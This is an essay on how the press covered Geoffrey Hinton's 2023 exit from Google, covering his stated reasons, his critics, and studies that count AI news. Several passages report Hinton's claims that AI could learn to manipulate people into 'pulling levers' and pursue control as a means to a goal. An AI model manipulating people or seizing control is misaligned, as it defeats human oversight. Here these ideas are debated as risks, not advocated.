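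The interview and the tweet still differed. In the article, Google was a proper steward of AI "until last year", but was now racing to release the same kind of technology as Microsoft, which had added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. The tweet praised Google without that time limit. Hinton's comments over the next few days help explain the difference. He told Lazarus that Google had been able to hold its chatbots back only while it was ahead, and that it had no choice once OpenAI had given its technology to Microsoft. *Why ‘godfather’ of AI Geoffrey Hinton quit Google to speak out* (2023), a Financial Times article reprinted in The Irish Times, reports that he said much the same on stage at EmTech Digital, where he argued that nobody could stop Google from competing with Microsoft in a capitalist system. So he thought the race was dangerous and blamed competition for it, but he did not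 blame Google for taking part.

Popular Science mentioned a Bloomberg report from the previous month in which many Google employees described "ethical lapses" in the company's development of AI. Hinton sounded less admiring two years later. He told Bartlett that Google had behaved responsibly in not releasing its chatbots, "possibly because they were worried about their reputation". He said OpenAI had no reputation to lose and could take the gamble.

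Google had little reason to argue with him. Jeff Dean, who had defended the company over Gebru's departure and was now its chief scientist, confirmed that Hinton was leaving. The Canadian Press' *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk more openly* reports that Dean credited Hinton with "foundational breakthroughs" and expressed appreciation for his contributions. Dean said Google remained committed to a responsible approach and, as quoted in B&T's *If I Hadn’t Done It, Somebody Else Would Have*, was "continually learning to understand emerging risks while also innovating boldly". He did not respond to Hinton's warnings about the dangers. According to Fast Company Middle East, Google also told reporters that Hinton had "retired" after ten years, a calmer word than "quit" and one that was accurate by Hinton's own account.

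Hinton also left because he wanted to say good things about Google, which fits badly with the picture of a man breaking with his employer. In an interview with MIT Technology Review, quoted by The Christian Science Monitor, he said that he could not discuss AI safety freely "as long as I'm paid by Google". But he also said that his praise for the company would be "much more credible if I'm not at Google anymore". He told Lazarus and the BBC the same. People do discount an employee's praise, though they might also discount, less heavily, the praise of someone who had sold Google his company and then worked there for a decade.

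### Regret

Hinton did not correct the line about regret in his tweets of 1 May, but he contradicted it that afternoon when Lazarus asked whether he regretted his lifetime's work. "I don't really have regrets," he said, then gave the excuse that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't, this time calling it the "standard" excuse. In Metz's account, the excuse had followed a statement of regret. Hinton added that until very recently the benefits had looked great and certain, and the risks distant and uncertain. His decision to work on AI might have turned out to be unfortunate, he said, but it was "a wise decision at the time".

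Lazarus is not always accurate. He calls the nineteenth-century mathematician George Boole Hinton's grandfather, when Boole was his great-great-grandfather. But he quotes Hinton's answer about regret directly, and two days later Hinton told the audience at EmTech Digital nearly the same thing. Asked on stage whether he regretted his life's work, Hinton said he had been mulling it over. He said that the present stage of AI "was not foreseeable" and that until very recently he had thought the existential threat was a long way off, and concluded, "So I don't really have regrets about what I do."

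On 8 October 2024, the day Hinton and John Hopfield won the Nobel Prize in Physics, a journalist again asked him about the regret in the Times article, according to Scienceline's *Nobel Prize in Physics goes to two AI innovators* (2024). Hinton distinguished between guilt over doing something you knew was wrong and regret over something you would do again in the same circumstances but which "may in the end not turn out well". He said his regret was the second kind. In Stockholm two months later, before the prize ceremony, he again said that he felt no guilt and would do the same again, but wished he had thought about safety earlier, according to the Canadian news site rdnewsnow. He also thought superintelligence, AI more capable than the cleverest people, might come within five to 20 years.

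In October and December 2024, Hinton said almost exactly what he had told Lazarus on 1 May 2023, that the decision was reasonable but may have been unfortunate. He therefore did not invent the distinction later to escape an embarrassing headline. Metz's paraphrase is compatible with it, especially if the words "a part of him" are kept. Hinton may also have spoken more gloomily in Toronto than he did a few days later in London, but we can't tell without a transcript of the interview. But people who read that a scientist regrets his life's work will probably think first of guilt, and the comparison with Oppenheimer encourages them to.

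Hinton's defence that the dangers were "not foreseeable" works better for some dangers than for others. He could fairly say that he had not foreseen how soon machines might become more intelligent than people, although he admitted to Bartlett that others had recognised the risk twenty years before. But he had been warning about lethal autonomous weapons since at least 2017, and he gave them to Bartlett as an example of risks that "were always very obvious". He had continued the research anyway, and in 2015 he had said that the prospect of discovery was too sweet. He could not defend that decision by calling the danger unforeseeable, but the "normal excuse" partly answers it, which may be why he needed both defences.

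Towards the end of the same interview, Bartlett asked Hinton whether he would have approached anything in his career differently. Hinton said he wished he had spent more time with his wife and with his children when they were little.

### Age, loyalty and a conference

On 1 May Hinton told Lazarus that his reasons for leaving were "complicated". He first gave his age, 75, and said he found technical work harder because it meant remembering "all sorts of fine details". He also wanted to praise Google and be believed, and to stop censoring himself as he had done as an employee, even though Google did not tell him what to say. He told the BBC the same day that it was time to retire, according to TechPowerUp (2023). But the tweet, which probably reached far more people than the Spectator interview, mentioned only his wish to speak about the dangers of AI.

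Hinton gave more weight to his age in later accounts. In June 2024 he told the University of Edinburgh that he had left "because I was old" and had used the opportunity to warn about AI. He had concentrated on the existential threat because people already recognised the other dangers, while many dismissed this one as science fiction. A year later he told Bartlett that the main reason was that he was 75 and wanted to retire, though he had done "a very bad job of that". He said he had been making more mistakes when he programmed, which annoyed him. His wish to warn about AI freely at the MIT Technology Review conference, two days after the Times published its story, explained only the "precise timing" of his departure.

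Hinton could have given the warning without leaving. He told Bartlett that Google had encouraged him to stay and work on AI safety, and had said he could do whatever he liked. He left because he felt it was wrong to damage a company while working for it, "even if you could get away with it". Yoshua Bengio, who said he had seen the resignation coming, had given the same explanation two years earlier. He thought Hinton could have stayed and spoken out, "but his sense of loyalty is such that he wouldn't". The Irish Times gives an example of this loyalty from 2018, when more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work for the US military. Hinton objected to the work on ethical grounds but did not sign. Instead, he raised his objection privately with Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder, who told him that he was "a bit upset about it too".

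Loyalty to Google connected Hinton's retirement with his warning. He had already begun to criticise the industry on CBS in March, while still at the company, but he had scruples about doing so as an employee, and he was worried enough to tell the New York Times when he retired. Hinton also said that an academic colleague had persuaded him to speak out. He doesn't seem to have named the colleague that week, and nobody has established whether the conversation came before or after he decided to retire.

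"Resigned in regret to warn" therefore only partly describes what he did. He did want to warn people, and he timed his departure so that he could. In his tweet he gave the warning as his reason for leaving, so reporters who repeated this had it from him. It is less clear that he would have stayed at Google if he had not wanted to give the warning. He says he was going to retire anyway. He said this most plainly afterwards, but he had told Lazarus and the BBC about his age on the first day. "In regret" is the least supported part of the phrase. Hinton denied having regrets within hours of the story appearing, and the regret he later accepted was about an outcome that nobody yet knows.

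The simpler story was still being told in October 2025, when the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* said that he "left the academy" for Google in 2013 and then, ten years later, left Google and began a campaign. In fact, he worked half-time at Google while keeping his university post, and he was well past the usual retirement age when he left.

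## How the story spread in May 2023 and who objected

Other news organisations followed the Times within hours. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) was on Fortune's website by 1.55 pm New York time on Monday. Hinton did not immediately respond to Prakash's request for comment, so she quoted him from the Times and from the CBS interview in March. CNN published a story the same day, which the Boston television station WHDH republished on its website.

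News agencies spread the story further on Tuesday. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle combined copy from two agencies in *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). A small news site in Lincoln, Illinois, ran Reuters' *Google AI pioneer says he quit to speak freely about technology's 'dangers'* (2023). The Pittsburgh news site TribLive ran the Associated Press' *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023), and The Christian Science Monitor printed the same text under its own headline. The Canadian Press supplied the story to newspapers in Canada.

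A news agency sells one text to many subscribers, who usually write their own headlines, so the long list of outlets makes the reporting look broader than it was. On those two days, nearly everything the outlets quoted from Hinton about his departure came from Metz's interview or from Hinton's tweet correcting Metz's article.

Some outlets repeated earlier coverage carelessly. DW credited Hinton with the phrase "profound risks to society and humanity", which comes from the pause letter he had not signed. Fox Business' *Google DeepMind CEO says human-level AI will be here* (2023), a story mainly about the DeepMind CEO's forecast, stated without qualification that Hinton "regrets his life's work". Digital Trends' *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to speak more freely on concerns* kept the Times's qualification that only a part of him did. Two Fortune writers gave different reasons for his regret.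 Prakash linked it to misuse of AI, while three days later Royle (2023), in *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked*, linked it to the threat to humanity. Neither quoted Hinton in support of the link.

The Associated Press reporters also offered a reason why the story was news. They wrote that sounding alarms about AI had become a popular pastime for people as different as Musk, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the 99-year-old Henry Kissinger, but that insiders' worries were attracting particular attention. CNN ended its article with an earlier warning from Lemoine, the Google engineer who had thought a chatbot was sentient. The article did not mention Gebru or Mitchell, whose supporters were soon complaining about this kind of omission.

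### Hinton's week of interviews

Drawing on a Guardian interview, Royle reports that Hinton was receiving a request to talk every two minutes. Hinton spoke to the BBC on 1 May, CNN on 2 May, the EmTech Digital conference on 3 May, and PBS and Reuters on 5 May. He also spoke to the Guardian and MIT Technology Review.

Hinton told Jake Tapper on CNN that he was "just a scientist who suddenly realized that these things are getting smarter than us". Korn reports in *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’ decided he had to ‘blow the whistle’* that Hinton wanted to "sort of blow the whistle". Hinton said he had not signed the pause letter because he did not think anyone could stop the progress. If people in America stopped, he said, people in China wouldn't. He had no alternative solution and wasn't sure the problem could be solved.

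MIT Technology Review's *The Future of Intelligence* (2023), the programme entry for Hinton's session at EmTech Digital, billed him as "the godfather of AI". It promised his thoughts on "the hype surrounding AI" and on future research, and mentioned neither danger nor Google, so the organisers probably wrote it before they knew he was leaving. Speaking over a video link from his home, Hinton told the audience that AI systems would have learned to manipulate people from every novel ever written and everything by Machiavelli. Even if such a system could not pull levers itself, he said, it could get people to pull them. Fortune (2023) printed the Associated Press account of the session.

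On PBS the presenter Geoff Bennett asked why an AI would want to take over and whether it would have to be sentient first. Hinton asked him to leave sentience out of it. He then repeated the argument about smaller goals he had given Lazarus on Monday, this time using the example of a traveller who has to find a taxi to reach the airport. He now also insisted that the argument holds for a machine with no inner life, which bears on an objection his critics made that week.

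Hinton's most widely reported remark of the second week compared AI with climate change. In Reuters' *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'* (2023), he said he did not want to devalue climate change, "but I think this might end up being more urgent". He explained that it is easy to say what people should do about climate change, which is to stop burning carbon, whereas with AI "it's not at all clear what you should do". He was thus comparing how well people understand the two problems at least as much as how much harm each might do. He called a pause in research "utterly unrealistic" and wanted a lot of money and effort spent immediately on finding out what could be done. The Star in Malaysia and the South China Morning Post in Hong Kong both carried the Reuters interview.

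Some coverage soon dropped Hinton's qualifications. On 8 May, Fortune's *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat* (Daniel, 2023) changed "might end up being more urgent" in its headline to the statement that AI is the bigger threat, and its text added that the threat of climate change "doesn't compare". The next evening, Christiane Amanpour introduced Hinton on PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023) with the same comparison but kept the "might". By then the rapper Snoop Dogg had mentioned Hinton's warning, and Hinton had told Wired that "Snoop gets it".

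Hinton was more moderate about remedies, and more political, than most of this coverage suggests. In a 5 May tweet quoted by Daniel, he said the possible benefits of AI were so great that companies should continue to develop it, but should put comparable resources into making it safe. He told the Guardian that he was a socialist who did not support private ownership of the media or of "the means of computation". He thought Google was behaving as responsibly as anyone could expect under capitalism, but that the law obliged it to serve its shareholders and not everybody.

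### The headlines

The table compares eight headlines from the first eight days and shows whether each story quoted Hinton's tweet denying that he had left to criticise Google.

| Story | "Godfather" | Regret | Departure | Danger | Tweet quoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times, 1 May | Yes | No | "Leaves" | "Danger ahead" | No, it came afterwards |
| Prakash, Fortune, 1 May | Yes | Yes | "Just quit" | Misuse by "bad actors" | No |
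| DW, 2 May | Yes | No | "Quits" | "Fears about the field" | Yes |
| Reuters, 2 May | No, "pioneer" | No | "Quit" | "Dangers" | Yes |
| Korn, CNN, 2 May | Yes | No | None | Not specified | No |
| Royle, Fortune, 4 May | Yes | No | "Quit" | None | No |
| Reuters, 5 May | No, "pioneer" | No | None | "More urgent" than climate change | No |
| Daniel, Fortune, 8 May | Yes | No | None | "Bigger threat" than climate change | No |

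Six of the eight headlines contain "godfather", and the other two are from Reuters. None mentions extinction, and only one mentions regret, which is surprising given how strongly the story is associated with a repentant inventor. These few headlines are not a proper sample, and editors elsewhere did mention regret. The newsletter of DeepLearning.AI, an online school, ran *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*, adding the qualifier "part of him" in the line below. The Times had left regret out of its headline on 1 May, but it titled an episode of its podcast The Daily *The Godfather of A.I. Has Some Regrets*. On the day the first story appeared, Hinton had denied having regrets.

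CNN, Reuters and DW quoted Hinton's correction within a day, but three of the four later stories in the table omit even its praise of Google's conduct. Royle's story includes praise because Hinton had praised the company again in the Guardian. Other news was also competing for attention. The Big Boss Interview podcast episode *AI's 'Godfather' quits Google amid dark warnings* covered him alongside the collapse of First Republic, the second-largest bank failure in American history, and a looming strike by Hollywood writers.

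### Washington and the statement of 30 May

On 4 May, three days after the Times article, Vice-President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at the White House to discuss the safety of their products. President Biden also took part. The day before, the Associated Press had mentioned the planned meeting as a sign that governments were listening to warnings about AI, but it did not say that Hinton's warnings had led to the meeting.

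President Biden and Vice President Harris met A.I. leaders the day before Hinton tweeted about spending more on safety, but Daniel gives the impression that the tweet led to the meeting. After quoting the tweet, Daniel continues, "To that end, President Biden and Vice President Harris met A.I. leaders". Hinton's resignation is also unlikely to have influenced the new rules for chatbots and similar systems that a European Parliament committee agreed on in the last week of April, when few people outside Google can have known he was leaving.

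The resignation seems to have affected who wanted Hinton's advice. Royle reports that the White House, Senator Bernie Sanders and Elon Musk had all approached him by 4 May. Hinton said he was "not a policy guy" and warned that the American government might not like what he had to say, since its defence department probably considered itself the only safe owner of the technology.

On 16 May Sam Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee. He said that if AI went wrong, it could go quite wrong, and suggested that the government license the most powerful models. ChatGPT's success had made him the obvious witness, so Congress would have had reason to call him regardless of what Hinton did.

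Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement. The signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other risks to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did Bengio, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and more than a hundred professors of AI. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence instead of a longer letter so that more people could agree to it.

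Hinton's signature is consistent with his refusal to sign the pause letter in March, since that letter called for a halt he thought impossible and the new statement named a danger without calling for any specific action. The lack of specific demands also made it easy for company heads to sign, and some newspapers suspected them of seeking publicity or friendly regulation. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, shared the statement and wrote that his government was looking at it very carefully. Nobody has shown that Hinton's resignation led to the statement or brought in signatures. The resignation may have helped, since the Center complained in the accompanying text that experts still found it hard to speak about the most severe risks, and Hinton had just spent a month speaking about them.

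### The women who had warned earlier

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who agreed that AI was dangerous. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, had organised Google employees against Project Maven, a contract to build image recognition for American military drones. She left Google in 2019; she says the company forced her out, while Google says she chose to go. In a tweet quoted in Thalen's *Google’s ex-AI chief praised for speaking out*, she said she did not dispute that AI posed risks but was "ceaselessly annoyed by the pattern". She said that women, including Gebru, Mitchell and herself, had "rung the AI alarm" years before and that their employer had retaliated.

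Whittaker went further in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*. She called Hinton's interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour" by someone who "didn't really show up" when younger colleagues were risking their careers. In her view, a senior scientist who stays silent while the company punishes people for raising concerns is endorsing the punishment. She also found it revealing whose warnings the press took seriously. Women, particularly Black women, had been the earliest and most specific critics, she argued, and now the public was "hearing it from the father, so it must be true".

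Mitchell similarly told the Associated Press, in the report that Fortune carried, that she was upset Hinton had not used his position at Google to speak out, especially after Gebru's exit. She called it "a privilege" that he could jump over discrimination, hate speech and faked pornography of women, which were already hurting people, "to worry about something farther off". They could also have named other women, such as Safiya Noble of the University of California, Los Angeles, whose 2018 book *Algorithms of Oppression* had shown that Google's search engine returned pornography for searches for "black girls".

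Tapper asked Hinton about the matter on CNN on 2 May, before most of these criticisms were published. According to a column in West Hawaii Today (2023), Hinton replied that Gebru and her colleagues had "rather different concerns from mine", which "aren't as existentially serious" as machines more intelligent than people taking over. He added that it is easier to voice concerns "if you leave the company first".

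The second half of that answer is weak. Speaking out after leaving may well have been easier for Hinton, who was 75 and had a fortune from the sale of DNNresearch, but Gebru and Mitchell had not planned their departures so that they could speak freely. "If personal ease is your metric, then you're not wrong," Whittaker told Fast Company, and she argued that employees have more power if they stay and refuse the work together. Hinton had talked about extinction on CBS in March while Google still employed him, apparently without trouble.

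The first half is harder to judge, because Hinton and Whittaker meant different things by "existential". He meant a danger to the whole human species. She asked how anyone could say that harms to Black people, women, disabled people and workers in insecure jobs are not existential, and suggested that a rich man who invests in AI companies calls a danger existential only when it could affect him too. Hinton did have an investment in Aidan Gomez's AI company, Cohere. But her suggestion is a guess about his motives, and it doesn't show that the larger danger is unreal. In his sense of the word, his ranking is correct if machines are at all likely to take over, but whether they are was in dispute.

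Whittaker denied that it was. She saw no evidence that large models had "the spark of consciousness", and noted that people could still unplug the servers. Her first point misses Hinton's argument, because he had told PBS that it did not depend on sentience. He had already answered the second by saying that AI systems could manipulate people. Neither could point to a system that existed in 2023 and settled the matter.

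Whittaker's charge that Hinton "didn't show up" is accurate as far as public action goes. He objected to Project Maven privately, so Whittaker would not have seen it, and his objection did not protect the employees who had signed the letter against the project. There seems to be no record of what, if anything, he said to Google's management about Gebru.

The critics also had some reason to think that Hinton was taking over their subject. Thalen quotes a Twitter user who wrote that his concerns were "the very same" ones for which Google had silenced Gebru and her team. Someone who had read only the Times article might well have agreed, because it gave more space to false content and lost jobs than to extinction, and Gebru had warned about disinformation in 2020. Hinton later said that people already recognised the dangers other than extinction. If so, part of the credit belonged to the women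 Tapper had asked him about on CNN.

Gebru attacked the idea of a machine with its own aims. She told the Guardian that it "ascribes agency to a tool rather than the humans building the tool" and so lets companies avoid responsibility, in an interview summarised in *Ousted Google ethics executive sees A.I. as a 'gold rush'* (Pringle, 2023). She wanted outside regulation because she thought companies profiting from AI would not restrain themselves. Hinton had told the same newspaper nearly the same thing about shareholders three weeks earlier. The two disagreed about whether a machine could escape its makers' control, but much less about the makers' motives.

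The West Hawaii Today column added a smaller objection, that Hinton was not a whistle-blower because he had disclosed nothing about what went on "behind Google's doors". This is fair, since he had no secret to tell and based his argument on the abilities of chatbots that anyone could try.

### Should he have spoken sooner, or stayed?

Parmy Olson, a technology columnist at Bloomberg, wrote in *Warnings from AI's 'godfather' should have come sooner* that Hinton's worries made sense but would have done more good several years earlier, when researchers "who didn't have retirement to fall back on" were raising the alarm. She had asked Hinton why he waited, but he declined to answer her questions.

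She cited Hinton's 2015 conversation with Bostrom as evidence that he had long been uneasy. The conversation supports her case that he worried about misuse, but it is weaker evidence that he worried about machines taking control, which he then thought was decades away.

Her larger subject was the hold that a few companies have over AI research. She argued that they employ so many of the field's scientists that criticism is bad for a career, and gave Whittaker's legal bills as an example. She hoped Hinton's departure would encourage others, and found one sign that it might in a tweet of 1 May by Catherine Olsson, who worked at the AI company Anthropic. Olsson wrote that she often thought about when she would quit, and that "I can already tell this move will influence me". Another of Olson's interviewees, the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, thought "the cat is out of the bag".

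Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's main AI laboratory, stayed at the company. Bove (2023), in *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’*, reports that he spoke at a Wall Street Journal event in New York on 2 May, the day after the news broke. Hassabis expected AI with human-level abilities within a few years or perhaps a decade, saw no reason for progress to slow, and wanted companies to develop the technology in "a cautious manner", with carefully controlled experiments. At the end of the month he signed the extinction statement. So it was possible to warn of extinction risk from AI without leaving Google, and Google had invited Hinton to stay and work on safety.

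Hinton has since praised Hassabis for taking the dangers seriously, but he says in Storyboard18's *“Godfather of AI” Geoffrey Hinton slams Big Tech for downplaying existential risks* that staying would not have suited him because nobody can take a company's money and remain uninfluenced by its interests. In the same interview, he called the usual story of his departure "a myth" and again attributed the decision to his age. Business Today (2025) reported these remarks in July 2025, two years after his correcting tweet, and noted that people had widely interpreted the resignation as a protest against Google's aggressive AI strategy.

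### Disagreement about the danger itself

Hinton's colleagues in the field were divided. Bengio told the Associated Press on 3 May that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton, but he thought telling people they were doomed didn't help. He attributed the difference to Hinton being "kind of a pessimistic person". Gomez, who co-invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, said that talk of chatbots launching nuclear weapons was "detached from the reality" of what they could do and harmed practical policy efforts. Hinton had invested in the company Gomez was running, so neither man's financial interest predicts his opinion very well.

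Yann LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award and the chief AI scientist at Meta, did not sign the statement of 30 May. In June he told the BBC that the idea that AI threatened humanity was "preposterously ridiculous". He had no doubt that machines would one day surpass people, but he thought there was time because researchers still lacked some of the basic ideas. He also thought they could decline to build a system if it turned out to be unsafe. He said people who feared a takeover were projecting human nature onto machines.

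Hinton's argument about smaller goals directly answers the charge of projection. The machine he describes has no human lust for power and seeks control only as a means to whatever goal people have given it. The argument alone can't settle whether real systems would behave this way. LeCun's confidence that nobody need build an unsafe system depends on somebody being able to stop. Hinton thought competition between Google and Microsoft, and between America and China, made that unlikely.

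Andrew Ng, who had helped found Google's deep-learning team, replied to the statement in a newsletter letter titled *Existential Risk?* (Ng, 2023). He named Hinton and Bengio as scientists he really respected, but said he did not understand how AI could lead to extinction. He accepted that AI could be biased or inaccurate, destroy jobs and concentrate power, but expected its benefits to health, safety and education to far outweigh these harms. He also cited the investor Marc Andreessen's argument that every new technology sets off a moral panic, as cars and elevators once did. Ng wrote that Musk, Gates and Hawking had caused a similar wave of fear about ten years earlier, but that this one was more intense and had "buy-in from prominent scientists".

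That last remark is a big concession. Earlier panics show that the public can be wrong about a technology, but they are weak evidence against scientists who helped create it and give a specific reason for their fear. Ng seems to have felt this too, since he promised to keep an open mind and talk to people who took the risk seriously.

He was sharper in October, when he accused large technology companies of encouraging fear of extinction so that governments would burden their smaller competitors with regulation. Hinton replied on X that his departure did not fit the theory, because he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. The reply was effective, although it relied on an account of his motives that he would later call a myth. It also applied only to him. Altman and Hassabis had signed the same statement as executives, and the suspicion that they stood to gain from regulation was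 harder to dismiss.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, blamed the press and the people who finance AI safety groups. In *2023*, her year-end essay in Techdirt, she dates the turning point to February, when the Times columnist Kevin Roose published a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. She argues that editors then competed for the most outlandish claim, until Time put "The End of Humanity" on its cover in June. She adds that organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity where it does the most good, had spent half a billion dollars on the subject since 2014, and that one of them provided most of the Center for AI Safety's money.

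Weiss-Blatt's account of the competition fits some of Hinton's coverage, especially the Fortune headline about climate change. It also implies that alarm was rising well before he resigned. Grant money explains less of the coverage, because it can pay for an open letter and the staff who promote it but doesn't explain why reporters were calling a retired computer scientist every two minutes. Weiss-Blatt does not discuss the resignation. One reader commented that she had left out a founder of the field who had quit his job at Google to warn people and said he regretted his life's work, and asked, "How's that for grift?"

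## What coverage counts, polls and experiments show

Weiss-Blatt dated the turn in AI coverage to February 2023, more than two months before Hinton left Google. Both this and the rival claim that his resignation set off the alarm are claims about quantity, but people have asserted a spike after 1 May more often than they have measured one. Several research groups have counted articles about AI in 2023, and pollsters questioned Americans about AI before and after the resignation. Most of the published counts cover half a year or a year at a time, so they are good evidence that coverage and concern rose but can't tell us much about how much the resignation story contributed.

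### Key events and news waves

News about a problem can increase even when the problem stays the same or lessens. Vasterman (2018), in *From Media Hype to Twitter Storm*, retells the sociologist Mark Fishman's 1978 study of a wave of reports about crimes against elderly people. A television reporter had grouped three small stories under one heading. Other reporters soon found more crimes that fitted it, and each report made the next one more newsworthy. A steep rise in coverage that feeds partly on earlier coverage, and not only on new events, is called a news wave. Vasterman (1995) had already argued that a sudden increase in news about subjects as different as illegal immigration and flesh-eating viruses might mean that the problem is getting worse, but often has another cause.

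News waves often begin with a key event, after which journalists report more on its whole subject, including similar matters they would have ignored before. *The Impact of Key Events on the Presentation of Reality* (Kepplinger and Habermeier, 1995) tested this using coverage of AIDS, earthquakes and truck accidents before and after three key events. Because coverage does not affect how many earthquakes occur, researchers can compare the number of reports with the number of earthquakes. According to Vasterman, after a key event the media reported similar events much more often and published many more statements, debates and opinions. Kepplinger and Habermeier add that journalists return to past events and make both past and new events seem very similar to the key event. Readers then get the false impression that such events are happening more often.

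Publicity also prompts interest groups to issue statements, politicians to respond and opponents to answer them, and reporters cover all of it. This is why Vasterman defines a media hype as a wave that starts with one event and grows through "self-reinforcing processes within the news production of the media".

If Hinton's resignation was a key event, reports on the dangers of AI in general should have increased, not only reports about him. Journalists should also have revived earlier warnings and departures and taken more interest in new ones. After a few weeks, coverage should have fallen back as other subjects took over. Some examples are consistent with the first stages: CNN brought up Lemoine again, and newspapers interviewed Gebru and Whittaker about their old warnings. But anyone who looks for such examples afterwards will find some, so testing the theory requires comparing how many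 there were before and after the resignation.

Another possibility is that the key event came earlier. On 2 May the Associated Press was already describing alarm about AI as a popular pastime. If the launch of ChatGPT or the pause letter had changed what editors thought worth printing, Hinton's resignation and similar stories would have received more coverage as a result. His CBS interview, just before newspapers reported the pause letter, apparently drew a muted response. That is equally consistent with this explanation and with the view that the resignation made the difference.

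Kepplinger and Habermeier distinguish three kinds of events. Media coverage cannot influence genuine events. Mediated events would have happened anyway, but the publicity their participants expect partly shapes them. Staged events happen for the sake of publicity. By these definitions, Hinton's retirement, which he timed for a conference, was a mediated event, and the extinction statement of 30 May was a staged one. Neither term implies that anyone was insincere.

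Researchers cannot repeat the earthquake test for most claims about AI risk, because they have no independent measure of how dangerous AI became in May 2023 to compare with the number of articles. Vasterman met the same difficulty with subjects such as random violence and child abuse, where heavy coverage changes both how people define the problem and how willing they are to report it. He concluded that researchers should study the form of a wave of coverage and leave aside whether it was exaggerated.

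Past departures from Google are an exception, because later coverage could not change how many there had been. Researchers could come close to the earthquake test by counting the articles that mentioned Gebru, Mitchell or Lemoine in the month before 1 May 2023 and the month after, excluding those prompted by other news about them. Any increase would have to come from a change in what journalists chose to cover.

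### Counts of articles

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) give the fullest count of AI coverage in the months around Hinton's resignation, in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*. They collected articles published between 31 May 2022 and 31 May 2023 on 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, eight of them American, five British and five Indian. After removing duplicates and pages that did not mention AI in the text, they had 5,846 articles. The monthly average rose 6.4-fold, from 132 in the six months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 to 842 in the six months after. They say in the abstract that attention rose tenfold, but these averages don't support that.

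The articles also mentioned danger more often. Ryazanov and colleagues used software to identify sentences about AI that contained expressions of danger, such as "risk" or "warn". The share of articles with at least one of these expressions rose from 37.7 per cent before the launch to 44.8 per cent after it. Multiplied by the monthly averages, that is roughly 50 such articles a month before the launch and 377 after it, about seven and a half times as many. Most of the increase came from the growth in AI coverage overall, and a smaller part from the change in tone.

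The share of expressions of warning tripled, a larger rise than for any other kind of danger language. Two people also read 400 of the danger sentences and judged that about a third of those from the earlier half-year presented AI as the source of the danger, compared with about two-thirds of those from the later one. Vague or very broad threats roughly doubled, to almost 30 per cent of the sentences. But the shift seems to have come mainly from particular misuses, including fraud and cheating in exams, which had little to do with machines taking control.

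The averages do not show how much of this was Hinton's doing, because they cover the six months after ChatGPT's launch, and five of those were over when he left Google. Ryazanov and colleagues left out the New York Times because it charges for access, so their sample lacks the article that broke the story. They also removed near-identical texts, which makes sense in a study of language. But much of the Hinton story spread as news agency copy, so a sample without duplicates will understate how widely people could read it.

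The size of the overall rise is also a little uncertain. The researchers found the articles through Google Search, which may favour recent pages, although they doubt that this seriously affected the results. Only about one per cent of the Fox News articles they collected came from the first six months. They built the study around ChatGPT, but they do not claim to have proved that even ChatGPT caused the changes in language.

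In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) counted the articles with AI as a main subject that appeared each year from 2010 to 2024 in the online editions of the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. There were very few until 2015. The number then rose to a peak in 2019, fell back, and surged in 2023. The yearly totals don't separate coverage in May 2023 from coverage of other events that year, such as OpenAI's board dismissing and then reinstating Sam Altman late that year.

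Vicsek and colleagues also closely read 208 articles from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and just five mentioned massive job losses. The most common complaint, found in more than half of the articles, was that AI did not work well enough. By May 2023 the Times was treating the risk of extinction as a reason for Hinton to leave Google, though much of this change in coverage had probably taken place before he resigned.

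The same articles show that former employees of technology companies were a recognised source of criticism well before Hinton resigned. Of the 32 articles that cited a former employee, 56 per cent focused more on the drawbacks of AI than on its benefits, compared with 30 per cent of those that cited a current company employee. Some of the critical articles were about Gebru. The difference does not prove that former employees make coverage more critical, since a reporter already writing a critical article has good reason to call a former employee.

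A few reporters write a large share of this coverage. Ryazanov and colleagues cite an analysis of 3,098 articles on AI published in four American and British outlets over eleven years, of which Metz wrote more than 200. Hinton chose to tell Metz, one of the most prolific AI reporters in the English-language press, about his resignation.

Sweden offers a small comparison with that press. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched the opinion pages of Swedish newspapers up to 25 October 2023 and found 318 articles that mentioned AI, of which 74 were really about it. Academics wrote 31 of the 74 and politicians wrote 14. The researchers sorted the articles by whether the main argument concerned a short-term risk, such as a problem already occurring, or a long-term one, such as a threat to humanity's existence. They report a growing emphasis on short-term risks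 from 2022 onwards.

That suggests Hinton did not reset the Swedish debate, though 74 articles are too few to reveal a change in any one month. Bruinsma and colleagues say that much media attention has turned to long-term risks and extinction since the pause letter. They name the journalist Ezra Klein, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Yudkowsky as examples of influential voices. They also cite a study of English-language news in which coverage of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, spiked around technical breakthroughs and policy debates.

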